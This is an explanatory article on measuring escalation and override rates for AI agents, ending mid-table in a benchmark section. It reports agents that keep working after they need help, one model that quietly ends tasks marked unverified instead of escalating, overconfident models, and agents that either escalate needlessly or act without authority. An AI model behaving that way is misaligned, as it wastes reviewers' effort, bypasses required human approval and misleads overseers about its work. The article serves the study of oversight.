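# Escalation and Override Rates in Evaluating AI Agents, and How Well They Measure Harm

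## What counts as an escalation, an override and a harm

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, issuing refunds or sending messages. Organisations that deploy agents often keep some decisions for people and count how often people get involved. An escalation hands a decision to a human before the agent acts. An override occurs when a human rejects, interrupts, corrects or reverses what the agent proposed or did. An escalation rate or override rate is the number of such events divided by a stated total. Developers, customers and researchers read both rates as signs of how well an agent keeps to its rules and how safe it is.

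*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical airline customer-service agent that handles refunds under four rules. It may not reveal other customers' personal data, pay a refund above 500 dollars without a supervisor's approval, or change a booking without the customer's explicit confirmation, and it must verify a caller's identity before it opens an account. Such rules make up the agent's policy, which sets out what it may do alone, what needs approval and what it must never do.

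Suppose a customer asks for a $620 refund on a cancelled flight. The agent looks up the fare and drafts the refund, but the sum is over the limit, so it escalates by sending the draft to a supervisor. The supervisor, who is the reviewer, sees an approval prompt, which is a request for a yes or no on one proposed action. If she allows the refund, the money goes out and there is no override. If she refuses it because the ticket was non-refundable, she has overridden the agent.

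### Kinds of escalation and override

The supervisor's prompt came from a fixed rule that applies to any refund above the limit, however sure the agent is. Coding agents work on the same principle at much higher volume. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by default asks the user before it runs a command or modifies a file. An agent can also stop on its own, for instance when a booking lists two fares and it cannot tell which one the customer paid. In other cases the customer demands a human, however confident the agent is. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists handing a customer-service ticket to a human among the ordinary tools an agent can call, next to sending an email. Someone reading a log of tool calls cannot distinguish these cases unless the operator also records the reason.

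How to interpret an escalation rate depends on why the agent escalated. If the airline lowers its limit from 500 to 200 dollars, the rate goes up even though the agent hasn't changed. A count of the agent's own questions is more informative about the agent, but few of those questions concern dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to sort 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, where a turn is one stretch of work from the agent's start to its next stop. The agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%). Asking for approval before an action, the reason closest to the refund case, accounted for 11%.

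Overrides differ mainly in when they happen. A refusal at a prompt comes before the action, so there is nothing to undo. An interruption comes during the work. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) describes how users of Manus, a commercial agent that operates a computer, can press "Take Over" mid-task, work on the machine themselves and then return control. In an edit, the supervisor changes a refund from 620 dollars to 540 and lets it go through, which a log with only "allow" and "refuse" will record as an approval. A rollback undoes something the agent has already done, such as cancelling a booking. The slowest kind is reversal on appeal, where a customer whom the agent turned down complains and a supervisor pays after all. This may happen weeks later and be recorded in the complaints file instead of the agent's log.

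Many interventions in these counts are hardly rejections of the agent's work. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had received enough help to carry on alone. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports a similar pattern, though it relies on people's recollections. Participants recalled the most consequential difficulty in each of 588 tasks, and 76.0% of the tasks moved forward because a person intervened. People mostly either added context or clarified requirements (35.2%), or diagnosed the problem or changed the method (34.7%). They edited part of the work in 3.2% of tasks and took it over in 0.7%.

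Companies define "interruption" differently. Anthropic counts one when the user stops the agent, so its figure is an override rate in the terms used here. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, counts one when the software stops to ask the user, which makes its figure an escalation rate.

### Two formulas for human intervention

Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of the field, gives explicit formulas, and Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, repeat them in a table of safety metrics. Xu describes the human intervention rate as how often a supervisor must step in, with manual approval, correction and rollback as examples, and writes:

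$$\text{InterventionRate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i$$

$$\text{InterventionsPerStep} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i}$$

Here *N* is the number of tasks, *i* indexes them, and *T<sub>i</sub>* is the number of steps the agent took in task *i*. Xu does not define *h<sub>i</sub>* and *H<sub>i</sub>* in words. Most likely, *h<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if a human intervened at least once during task *i* and 0 otherwise, and *H<sub>i</sub>* is the number of interventions. InterventionRate is then the share of tasks with any intervention. If *h<sub>i</sub>* were a count, the same formula would give the mean number of interventions per task, which can exceed 1. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a vendor's case study of its own system, reports such a mean, 2.9 human interventions per request, with a median of 2.

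Xu's list includes manual approval, so a supervisor who approves raises the rate as much as one who refuses. The formulas therefore count escalations and overrides together. To get the override rate alone, an operator has to restrict *h<sub>i</sub>* and *H<sub>i</sub>* to refusals, corrections and reversals.

InterventionsPerStep also pools the steps from all tasks, so long tasks weigh more than short ones. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, instead takes the share of time steps under intervention in each run, then averages over the runs. If a 10-step task and a 90-step task each have a single one-step intervention, pooling gives 2 in 100, or 2%, while averaging the two rates (10% and 1.1%) gives about 5.6%.

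Papers also differ in how they count interventions. Suppose an agent takes 38 steps in all, and partway through the user takes over for 12 steps and then hands back control. *CowPilot* (2025), a framework for shared web browsing, counts one intervention, since a takeover lasts until the agent resumes. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) also counts one, but adds an "intensity", the ratio of human to agent steps, which here is 12 to 38, or about 32%. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for mixed teams of humans and agents, defines its Human Intervention Rate as the human share of all steps, which here is 12 of 50, or 24%.

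### One log, three override rates

The choice of denominator can matter more than any of this. In a hypothetical month, one agent took or proposed 2,000 actions over 100 sessions. The policy required an approval prompt for 400 of those actions. Reviewers refused 12 of the 400, across 8 sessions, and there were no other overrides.

| Denominator | Calculation | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | 12 / 400 | 3% |
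| Actions | 12 / 2,000 | 0.6% |
| Sessions with at least one refusal | 8 / 100 | 8% |

All three figures are correct. The 3% is how often reviewers refuse when the system asks them. The 0.6% is the same refusals as a share of all 2,000 actions, including 1,600 that reviewers had no chance to refuse. The 8% is the share of sessions with at least one refusal, and it counts a session once even if it had several. The escalation rate for this log is 20%, or 400 of 2,000 actions. Xu's InterventionsPerStep is also 20% if granted approvals are included, and InterventionRate could reach 100% if every session had at least one prompt.

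These figures can change even when the agent's behavior does not. If the operator stops prompting for 200 routine actions that reviewers always approved, only 200 prompts remain for the same 12 refusals. The override rate per prompt doubles to 6%, while the rates per action and per session stay the same. If a new version does the same work in steps half the size, the rate per action falls to 0.3%. A refusal can also change the number of actions, because the agent may then try several other routes. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) accounts for this in its model of agent evaluation, where the number of points at which a human could step in is random and may depend on earlier interventions.

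Published rates use all of these denominators and others. Cursor reports that its classifier, which automatically checks actions that need a judgement of context, blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats in that mode. Anthropic reports interruptions per turn for its customers, but for its own staff it reports interventions per session, which fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025.

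OpenAI reported that more than half of successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. This figure excludes failed tasks, including those that failed despite human help. Press accounts disagree on what the hours measure. Fortune (2026) describes them as the time the agents spent, while eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes them as the estimated time a human would need. Nobody can use such figures to rank the three companies' agents.

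### Violations, near misses and harm

An override rate, even with a clear denominator, measures only how often reviewers overrode the agent. People usually want to know whether the agent broke its policy or hurt somebody, but an override, a policy violation and a harm can each happen without the others.

A policy violation is a broken rule, whatever its consequences. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered the booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so the violation harms nobody. It is still worth recording, because anyone who guessed a reference number could gain access the same way.

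A near miss is an event that would have caused a loss if something hadn't stopped it. For example, the refund agent drafts a refund of 6,200 dollars instead of 620, and the supervisor notices the extra zero and refuses it. The agent has followed the approval rule, and the airline loses nothing.

Harm is actual loss or injury to users, the operator or third parties, and it can occur without a violation. For example, a fraudster could pass the airline's identity check with stolen details and claim 40 refunds of 490 dollars in a month. The agent would verify each caller as the policy requires, and each payment would be under the limit. The airline would lose 19,600 dollars, but the log would contain no escalations, overrides or violations.

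Rabanser and colleagues recount a real case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, but the airline refused the refund because its policy ruled out such claims. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay damages. A rule about large payments would not have caught this, because the harmful step was advice and the transaction was an ordinary ticket sale.

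Some safety scores are defined in a way that leaves out harm the rules permit. Rabanser and colleagues calculate risk as the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by the average severity of those violations. A language model grades severity as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). If 4 of 100 tasks have violations, graded 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the risk is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 and the safety score is 0.98. This method usefully separates how often an agent breaks rules from how badly it breaks them. But it counts severity only for violations, so the 40 fraudulent refunds would add nothing to the risk unless a constraint prohibited them. The severity grades are also a model's judgments rather than measured losses.

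### Reading a rate as a proxy

A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of another that is harder to observe. Override rates are an attractive proxy for harm because a refusal is logged at once, whereas fraud can take weeks to surface and some customers never complain. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, tells operators to record every human approval decision with its time and the reviewer's identity. Once that record exists, an override rate takes almost no work to compute.

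It is less clear what the rate indicates. Lassiter and Bent list it under safety. *SEA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that improve from task to task, counts manual corrections, rollbacks and other user interventions, and treats the total as a measure of how far the agent's actions depart from the user's intent. *Wink* (2026), which tests a system that corrects coding agents when they go wrong, found 4.2% fewer engineer interventions per session in a live trial and took this as a sign of more autonomy. *HAS-Bench* makes the most modest claim, that its rate describes the cost and intensity of human involvement, and warns that a higher value need not mean better performance. That seems the right starting point, and any broader interpretation of the rate needs evidence.

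In Anthropic's data, users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. The experienced users also let the agent run without any manual approval more often, in over 40% of sessions compared with roughly 20% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in, but says experienced users may also bring harder tasks. Under either explanation, experienced users' higher override rate is not evidence of a worse agent.

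The 12 refusals in the log have the same weakness. They may be all the bad actions that reached a reviewer or only 12 of 60, and the refusal rate is 3% of prompts either way. To tell which, we need the detection rate, which is the share of wrong or dangerous actions put to a reviewer that the reviewer stops.

Any published rate should therefore be assessed separately for what it shows about conformity to policy and what it shows about harm. An agent conforms to policy if it escalates the cases it must (escalation recall) without also escalating many it could have handled alone (escalation precision). The harm to consider includes any caused by actions that the policy permits and no reviewer sees.

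## How an agent comes to escalate

Some escalations come from a fixed rule, such as the airline's 500-dollar limit. In other cases, the agent has to decide whether a question is worth a person's time. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) treats that decision as a comparison of two costs. The agent's proposed action is correct with probability *p*. A wrong action costs *c<sub>w</sub>*, a review costs *c<sub>l</sub>* (mostly the reviewer's time), and a correct action costs nothing.

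If the agent acts alone, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times *c<sub>w</sub>*. If it escalates, the cost is *c<sub>l</sub>* however likely the action was to be right. Escalation is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,c_w > c_l$$

Dividing both sides by *c<sub>w</sub>* and solving for *p* gives

$$p < 1 - \frac{c_l}{c_w} = \tau^*$$

where *τ\** is the threshold below which the agent should ask.

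Suppose a review costs the airline 5 dollars and a wrong refund decision costs it 20 dollars on average. The threshold is then 1 − 5/20, or 75%. If the agent has a 90% chance of being right, acting alone has an expected cost of 2 dollars, which is less than the cost of a review. At 60% the expected cost is 8 dollars, so the agent should ask. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an error costs twice as much as a review, the threshold is 50%, and if it costs fifty times as much, the threshold is 98%.

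This derivation assumes that the reviewer is always right, since DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treat the human's decision as the correct answer. A reviewer who sometimes misses errors makes escalation less valuable, which lowers the threshold. The two authors also assume that both costs are known and fixed. The cost of a review is fairly easy to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which applies a similar threshold to content moderation, multiplies the reviewers' time by their hourly rate. The cost of an error is harder to estimate because one agent may both issue small refunds and handle personal data, and a single average would not fit either task.

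The basic idea is much older than language models. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) links it to research on the reject option, including a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, in which a classifier may leave an input unlabeled. In later work on learning to defer, such as that of Madras, Pitassi and Zemel in 2018, the input goes to an outside expert instead. The classifier and the deferral rule are trained together, so the division of work can reflect what the classifier and the expert each do well.

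### When the agent misjudges its own accuracy

An agent can compare only its own estimate of *p* with the threshold, and that estimate may be wrong. If the estimate is too high by *μ*, the agent escalates when *p* + *μ* < *τ\**, which is the same as *p* < *τ\** − *μ*.

An agent that overrates itself by 10 points therefore behaves as if the airline's threshold were 65%. It acts on a case it has a 70% chance of getting right, at an expected cost of $6, when a review would have cost $5. An agent that underrates itself by 10 points behaves as if the threshold were 85%. It escalates a case it has an 80% chance of getting right, spending $5 to avoid an expected loss of $4. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises as the bias grows in either direction.

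An escalation rate cannot show whether an agent is overconfident or has a low threshold for acting. An agent with a 75% threshold and 10 points of overconfidence acts on the same cases as a well-calibrated agent with a 65% threshold.

### Implicit thresholds in eight models

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried to measure confidence and threshold separately in eight language models, two from each of four families. Their test cases came from records of human decisions: whether hotel guests kept or cancelled a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd workers labelled a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. They used a fifth dataset, on ethical dilemmas involving self-driving cars, as a robustness check.

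Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and a hint about how predictable such cases are, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model then predicted the human decision. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. The hint gives the model a value for *p*, so differences in how often models escalate at the same stated accuracy should mostly reflect their thresholds.

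Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but their overall escalation rates differed widely. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the line crosses 50%. They call this the model's implicit threshold.

| Family | Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
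| Qwen | Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |
| Llama | Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama | Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |

A value over 100% means the fitted line stays above a 50% escalation rate even for predictions that are certain to be right. If an error is weighted four times as heavily as a review, the best threshold is 75%, so GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B act too readily and the other six models escalate too often. Larger models don't consistently have higher or lower thresholds. The larger Qwen model's threshold is 25 points higher than the smaller one's, while GPT-5-mini's is 38 points lower than that of the smaller GPT-5-nano. These figures are rough because some models' escalation rates go up and down as accuracy rises, which a straight line can't capture, but gaps of 25 and 38 points are probably too wide to come from the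 fit alone.

The researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by removing the hint and finding the stated accuracy at which the model had escalated equally often. For example, if a model escalated 30% of cases both without a hint and with a hint that put accuracy at 85%, its self-estimate was 85%. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

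A model's average estimate of its own accuracy can hide large errors in both directions. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on toxic comments. A model's confidence also doesn't predict its threshold for escalating. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest average estimate, 97%, but still escalated heavily when it had a hint.

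The method assumes that a model applies the same threshold with and without a hint. If a model is more cautious simply because it has no hint, the result will look like underconfidence. The ethical dilemmas show that models also respond to something other than stated accuracy. The six models tested on them escalated between 68% and 100% of the time, and the hint made little difference for most of them.

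DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move two of the models towards the 75% threshold. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating raised its share of correct choices between acting and escalating only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Extended reasoning alone left it at 61.9%, but the two together raised it to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini started at 64.7% and reached 75.8% with the statement alone, 73.2% with extended reasoning alone and 87.1% with both. The runs with extended reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, against 250 elsewhere, so small differences between these scores mean little.

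Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of a review. The trained model made the right choice in at least 98.3% of tests on every dataset, including film preferences, which were not in its training data.

But without the hint, the model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with that figure. At a cost ratio of four, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught it to apply a threshold, but not to estimate its own accuracy reliably. A deployed agent is rarely given such an estimate, so the near-perfect scores are weak evidence of how it would do in practice.

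### Escalating partway through a task

Each trial in *Act or Escalate?* is a single binary decision, and the second turn explicitly offers the option to escalate. An agent in the middle of a long task gets no such prompt and has to recognise for itself that it should stop.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents by introducing faults into the working environment of 102 solvable repair tasks. Some faults, such as a read-only source folder, required outside help. Eight models each had up to 80 steps per task. In 98.6% of the runs that needed help, the agent gathered enough evidence to show this, on average by about step 7.5. The agents then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of the runs continued until the 80-step limit.

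Adding a tool for requesting human help, with instructions on when to use it, cut the later calls to 17.5 and the runs that hit the limit to 6.7%. With the tool, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro requested help in 93.7% of the runs that needed it, but Qwen3-Coder 30B did so in only 19.7%. Qwen3-Coder 30B seldom ran to the limit, however. It usually stopped without escalating, by ending the task and marking the result as unverified. A count of help requests would not distinguish it from agents that never stopped.

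On a long task, the agent may also be able to find the answer itself or do other work while it waits for a reply. The simple cost rule leaves out these options, but *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models them mathematically. In its running example, a purchasing agent doesn't know the longest delivery time its manager will accept. In each period, the agent can search earlier orders for the answer, work on parts of the task that don't depend on it, or wait. It can also send the manager a question and withdraw it if a search succeeds first. Delays, searches, questions and answers each have a cost.

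Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. An agent with no other work left should therefore ask the manager after a certain number of failed searches. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the agent should ask at once if interrupting the manager is no worse than 1.5 periods of delay. If the interruption is as bad as three periods of delay, the agent should ask after one failed search, and if it is as bad as 60, after six.

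An agent that has other work to do can be better off asking the manager sooner. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, one search is enough to find out, and the manager is available in half of all periods. With the costs that Wang and colleagues use, an agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails, so the manager ends up answering in 50% of cases.

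An agent with one unit of work left should ask immediately. If the manager is available, the agent gets the answer while it works. Otherwise it searches, and withdraws the question if it finds the answer. The agent now sends a question in 100% of cases, up from 50%, and the manager answers in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of cases.

The option to withdraw questions has the same effect. For the agent with work left, it raises the manager's share of answers from 50% to 75% while total expected cost falls from 3.60 to 3.55. The reduction is small, and the model assumes the agent knows all the probabilities and the manager's answers are correct. Still, the example shows that an agent that asks less is not necessarily better.

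Shaikh's paper gives the opposite counterexample, in which the escalation rate falls as results get worse. Its agent escalates to a stronger AI model instead of a person. The agent updates its estimated chance of success at each step and escalates when the estimate drops below a threshold, which can change as the work proceeds. Shaikh simulated 40,000 queries, then made some that the agent would get wrong look like ones it would get right. When Shaikh disguised 30% of the failures this way, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, because the agent kept the cases it was confidently wrong about.

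Shaikh designed the simulated data, so the result shows what miscalibration would do, not how common it is. A small test with real models suggests that miscalibration does occur. Of 257 programming tasks, the smaller of two coding models handed 37% to the larger one, on average 29% of the way through an answer. This raised accuracy from 62.3% to 74.7% for about the same amount of generated text. But early in an answer, the smaller model's estimate separated successes from failures no better than chance. The estimate became more informative as the answer went on, so an agent that escalates early saves work but relies on weaker evidence.

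### Fixed rules

Developers can train an agent to escalate, or they can use an external rule to require escalation. Anthropic does some of this training with Claude by creating ambiguous situations and reinforcing the choice to pause. It reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. Escalation learned this way still depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty.

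*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that combines the two approaches. The agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. The second and third conditions apply even when the agent is 99% sure. They are useful where errors are very expensive, because the first condition then needs a more accurate estimate than the agent can give. If an error costs a thousand times as much as a review, the threshold for the chance of success is 99.9%, and none of the self-estimates described above is accurate enough to apply it.

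In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, checks actions in place of the user. When it blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can try another approach. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total during a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. Users cannot change either limit. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action. Anthropic describes the rule as a backstop against an agent that repeatedly tries to do something the user wouldn't want.

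This rule counts the classifier's decisions, which can be wrong, and doesn't use the agent's own estimate of *p*. Anthropic's documentation says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 calls, so longer sessions are more likely to reach the limit. If nobody is there to answer a prompt, as in an automated run, reaching the limit normally doesn't lead to escalation. The blocked action doesn't run, and Claude keeps working.

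### Four causes of a changed escalation rate

Apart from escalations that fixed rules trigger, an agent's escalation rate depends on how hard its cases are, how competent it is, how well it estimates its own accuracy, and what threshold it uses for escalating. A change in the rate can therefore have at least four causes.

Suppose the airline's agent handles 1,000 cases a month with a threshold of 75%. It has a 95% chance of being right on 700 simple cases, 80% on 100 moderate ones and 60% on 200 hard ones. If its estimates are accurate, it escalates the 200 hard cases, a rate of 20%. The next month, the rate is 30%. Any one of these changes could explain it:

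| Cause | What changed |
|---|---|
| Case difficulty | The month brought 100 more hard cases and 100 fewer simple ones |
| Competence | The agent's chance of being right on moderate cases fell to 70%, and it estimates this correctly |
| Calibration | The agent is still right on 80% of moderate cases but puts its chance at 70% |
| Threshold | A new instruction raised the threshold to 85% |

The airline can check whether its cases have become harder by running last month's cases through this month's agent, without letting it issue real refunds. If the agent again escalates 20% of them, its behavior hasn't changed and the new cases are harder. Chen and colleagues rule out differences in difficulty by comparing runs with the same model, task and fault.

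To measure competence, the airline can turn escalation off in a test environment and score the agent's answers on a fixed set of cases with known solutions. In an example from Chen and colleagues, such a score stayed flat while escalation rose. They added a monitor to Qwen3-Coder 30B that reminded the model to review its options when a pattern of errors suggested it was stuck. Requests for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of the runs that needed it. On tasks with no fault, the model solved 50.3% without the monitor and 49.0% with it, a difference well within chance.

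To check the agent's calibration, the airline can record its estimated chance of success before each answer, group the cases by estimate and count how many it got right in each group. If it was right on 80 of the 100 cases that it rated at 70%, it is underconfident. The airline should check each type of case separately, since errors like those of GPT-5-mini cancel out in an overall average. Shaikh also recommends the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). An agent that gives every case the same estimate can match its average accuracy exactly without identifying which cases to escalate, and the Brier score penalises this.

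The airline can measure the threshold with the hints from *Act or Escalate?*. It tells the agent how likely the agent is to be right, varies that figure across test cases and finds the level at which the agent escalates half the time. If that level has moved from 75% to 85%, the threshold has changed, possibly because of a product setting rather than the model. Auto mode, for instance, nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several plans would start in this mode from 14 August. A team whose agent asked fewer questions in September than in July would need to check that setting before attributing the drop to a better model.

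## Measuring whether escalations follow the policy

An agent can have a sensible implicit threshold and still fail to escalate cases that its policy requires it to escalate. To check an agent against its policy, someone has to label each case as requiring escalation or not, then compare the label with what the agent did. This comparison puts each case in one of four cells.

| | Escalated | Handled alone |
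|---|---|---|
| Escalation required | *a*: required escalation | *b*: missed escalation |
| Escalation not required | *c*: needless escalation | *d*: permitted work |

The escalation rate is *a* plus *c*, divided by all cases, so it mixes required escalations with needless ones. Four other rates keep them apart:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{a}{a+c} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

$$\text{needless-escalation rate} = \frac{c}{c+d} \qquad \text{unauthorised-action rate} = \frac{b}{b+d}$$

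Escalation precision is the share of escalations that were required, and escalation recall is the share of required escalations that the agent made. The needless-escalation rate is the share of cases the agent escalated but could have handled alone. The unauthorised-action rate is the share of cases it handled alone but should have escalated. The numerator of this last rate should include only cases in which the agent acted. If it turned a customer away without asking anyone, it missed an escalation but took no unauthorised action.

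### Two agents with the same escalation rate

Suppose 100 of an airline's 1,000 cases require escalation. Agents A and B each escalate 100 cases, but A escalates 90 of the required cases and B escalates only 30.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Required escalations made | 90 | 30 |
| Missed escalations | 10 | 70 |
| Needless escalations | 10 | 70 |
| Permitted work | 890 | 830 |
| Escalation rate | 10% | 10% |
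| Precision | 90% | 30% |
| Recall | 90% | 30% |
| Needless-escalation rate | 1.1% | 7.8% |
| Unauthorised-action rate | 1.1% | 7.8% |

The escalation rate is 10% for both, although B misses seven times as many required escalations. Precision and recall are equal here only because each agent escalates exactly as many cases as the policy requires. In general,

$$\text{recall} = \text{precision} \times \frac{\text{escalation rate}}{\text{share of cases that require escalation}}$$

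An agent that escalated 300 cases, 95 of which required escalation, would have a recall of 95% but a precision of only 32%. It would be safer than A as measured by recall, but would send reviewers three times as much work.

A single score for correct decisions can also mislead. *SCOPE* (2026), which presents a method for turning written policies into checkable programs, includes a task that labels each conversation true if the agent was right to escalate or right not to, and false otherwise. By that measure, A is right in 98% of cases and B in 86%. Because 900 of the 1,000 cases needed no escalation, an agent that never escalates is right in 90%, more than B.

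*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes measures with similar names that give different numbers for the same log. Its escalation precision counts an escalation as correct if it confirmed a required approval or if the human review changed the outcome. Suppose the airline's agent needlessly escalates a 300-dollar refund and the supervisor happens to notice a wrong fare. This escalation is correct under the paper's definition but needless under the simple one. With the paper's definition, useful questions raise the agent's score, but the score also depends on the reviewer, because a more attentive supervisor would raise it even if the agent stayed the same.

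The paper's "false-autonomy rate" is the fraction of unauthorised actions that the agent executed without escalating. The natural denominator is every action the agent had no authority to take alone, so B's rate is 70 in 100, or 70%, rather than 7.8%. Published "false autonomy" figures this far apart can therefore describe the same agent. The over-escalation rate divides needless escalations by all cases, which gives B 7.0%. The paper's recall is close to the simple one but requires the agent to escalate before acting, so paying the refund and reporting it afterwards doesn't count. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test any of these measures on data.

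### Where the "required" label comes from

Cases that require escalation are easiest to label when the policy sets an explicit rule. A script can compare every refund request with the airline's 500-dollar limit and mark the ones above it. Other rules are harder to apply. Twilio's *Escalate to human agent*, documentation for customer-service software, suggests telling an agent to escalate when the customer explicitly asks for a human, when two attempts to solve the problem have failed, or when the conversation involves billing disputes or account security. A request for a human is easy to find in a transcript, but reviewers could disagree about whether a customer who mentions a forgotten password has raised an account security issue.

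Even a rule based on counting needs detailed definitions. *SCOPE* requires escalation once a user has raised the same unresolved request at least three times. Rephrasing the request counts, as does a complaint such as "that didn't work", but adding a new constraint or asking a separate question does not. Even with these definitions, someone has to judge whether the third message repeats the same request.

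When applying a rule takes judgement, several people can label each case independently. Armesto and Kolb recommend reporting how much the reviewers disagree, which seems wise, since people can differ over how risky the same action is. A three-to-two vote produces a label as definite as a unanimous one, but an agent that disagrees with the majority in a split vote may not have made a mistake.

Designers of simulated environments write each case and its correct answer together, so the label exists before the agent starts. Evaluators can then run the same case thousands of times and compare agents on it. But the designers have to decide what the correct answer is, and they can get it wrong.

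None of these methods helps much when the policy gives no answer. The airline's four rules, for example, don't cover a verified customer who wants a 300-dollar refund paid to a card in somebody else's name. The amount is under the limit, but few supervisors would want the agent to decide this alone. Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that some norms are tacit, contested or quickly changing, and argue that a system should expose the missing authority instead of writing a rule that only appears to settle the question.

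A case can also meet a policy's conditions both for acting alone and for escalating. In an illustrative policy from the same paper, a travel agent may rebook an employee's trip alone if the trip is domestic, in the same cabin and costs at most 200 dollars more. It must escalate if the trip is international, costs over 200 dollars more or carries a visa risk. If a domestic, same-cabin rebooking for an extra 150 dollars moves the trip past the date the traveller's visa expires, both rules apply, and the policy doesn't specify which takes precedence. Most people would probably escalate, but an automatic label would depend on which rule the script checked first.

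It is safer to label such cases "unclear" and calculate the rates both ways. Suppose 20 of the cases that agent A handled alone turn out to be unclear. If none of them required escalation, A's recall is still 90%. If all of them did, A made 90 of 120 required escalations, and its recall is 75%. Reporting the range shows how much the score depends on the policy's gaps.

### A benchmark of asking for help

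*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask for information they cannot find themselves. Researchers at the data company Scale AI took 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks that leading models could usually solve, and had annotators remove or obscure three to five pieces of information in each. Of the 1,131 resulting gaps, 42% were missing values, 36% ambiguous requests and 22% contradictions. For example, one database question required a count of "quick pit stops" but did not define "quick".

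The agent could put questions to a simulated human. A separate language model compared each question with a list of the gaps, and returned the missing information if the question matched one. Otherwise it replied that the question was irrelevant. Precision is the share of questions that matched a gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolved. Trinh and colleagues combine the two in a score called Ask-F1:

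$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

This harmonic mean is low if either precision or recall is low. An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%.

The table gives results for four models current in spring 2026. The first two columns of figures show the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information supplied and then with the option to ask.

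| Tasks | Model | Solved, full information | Solved, able to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
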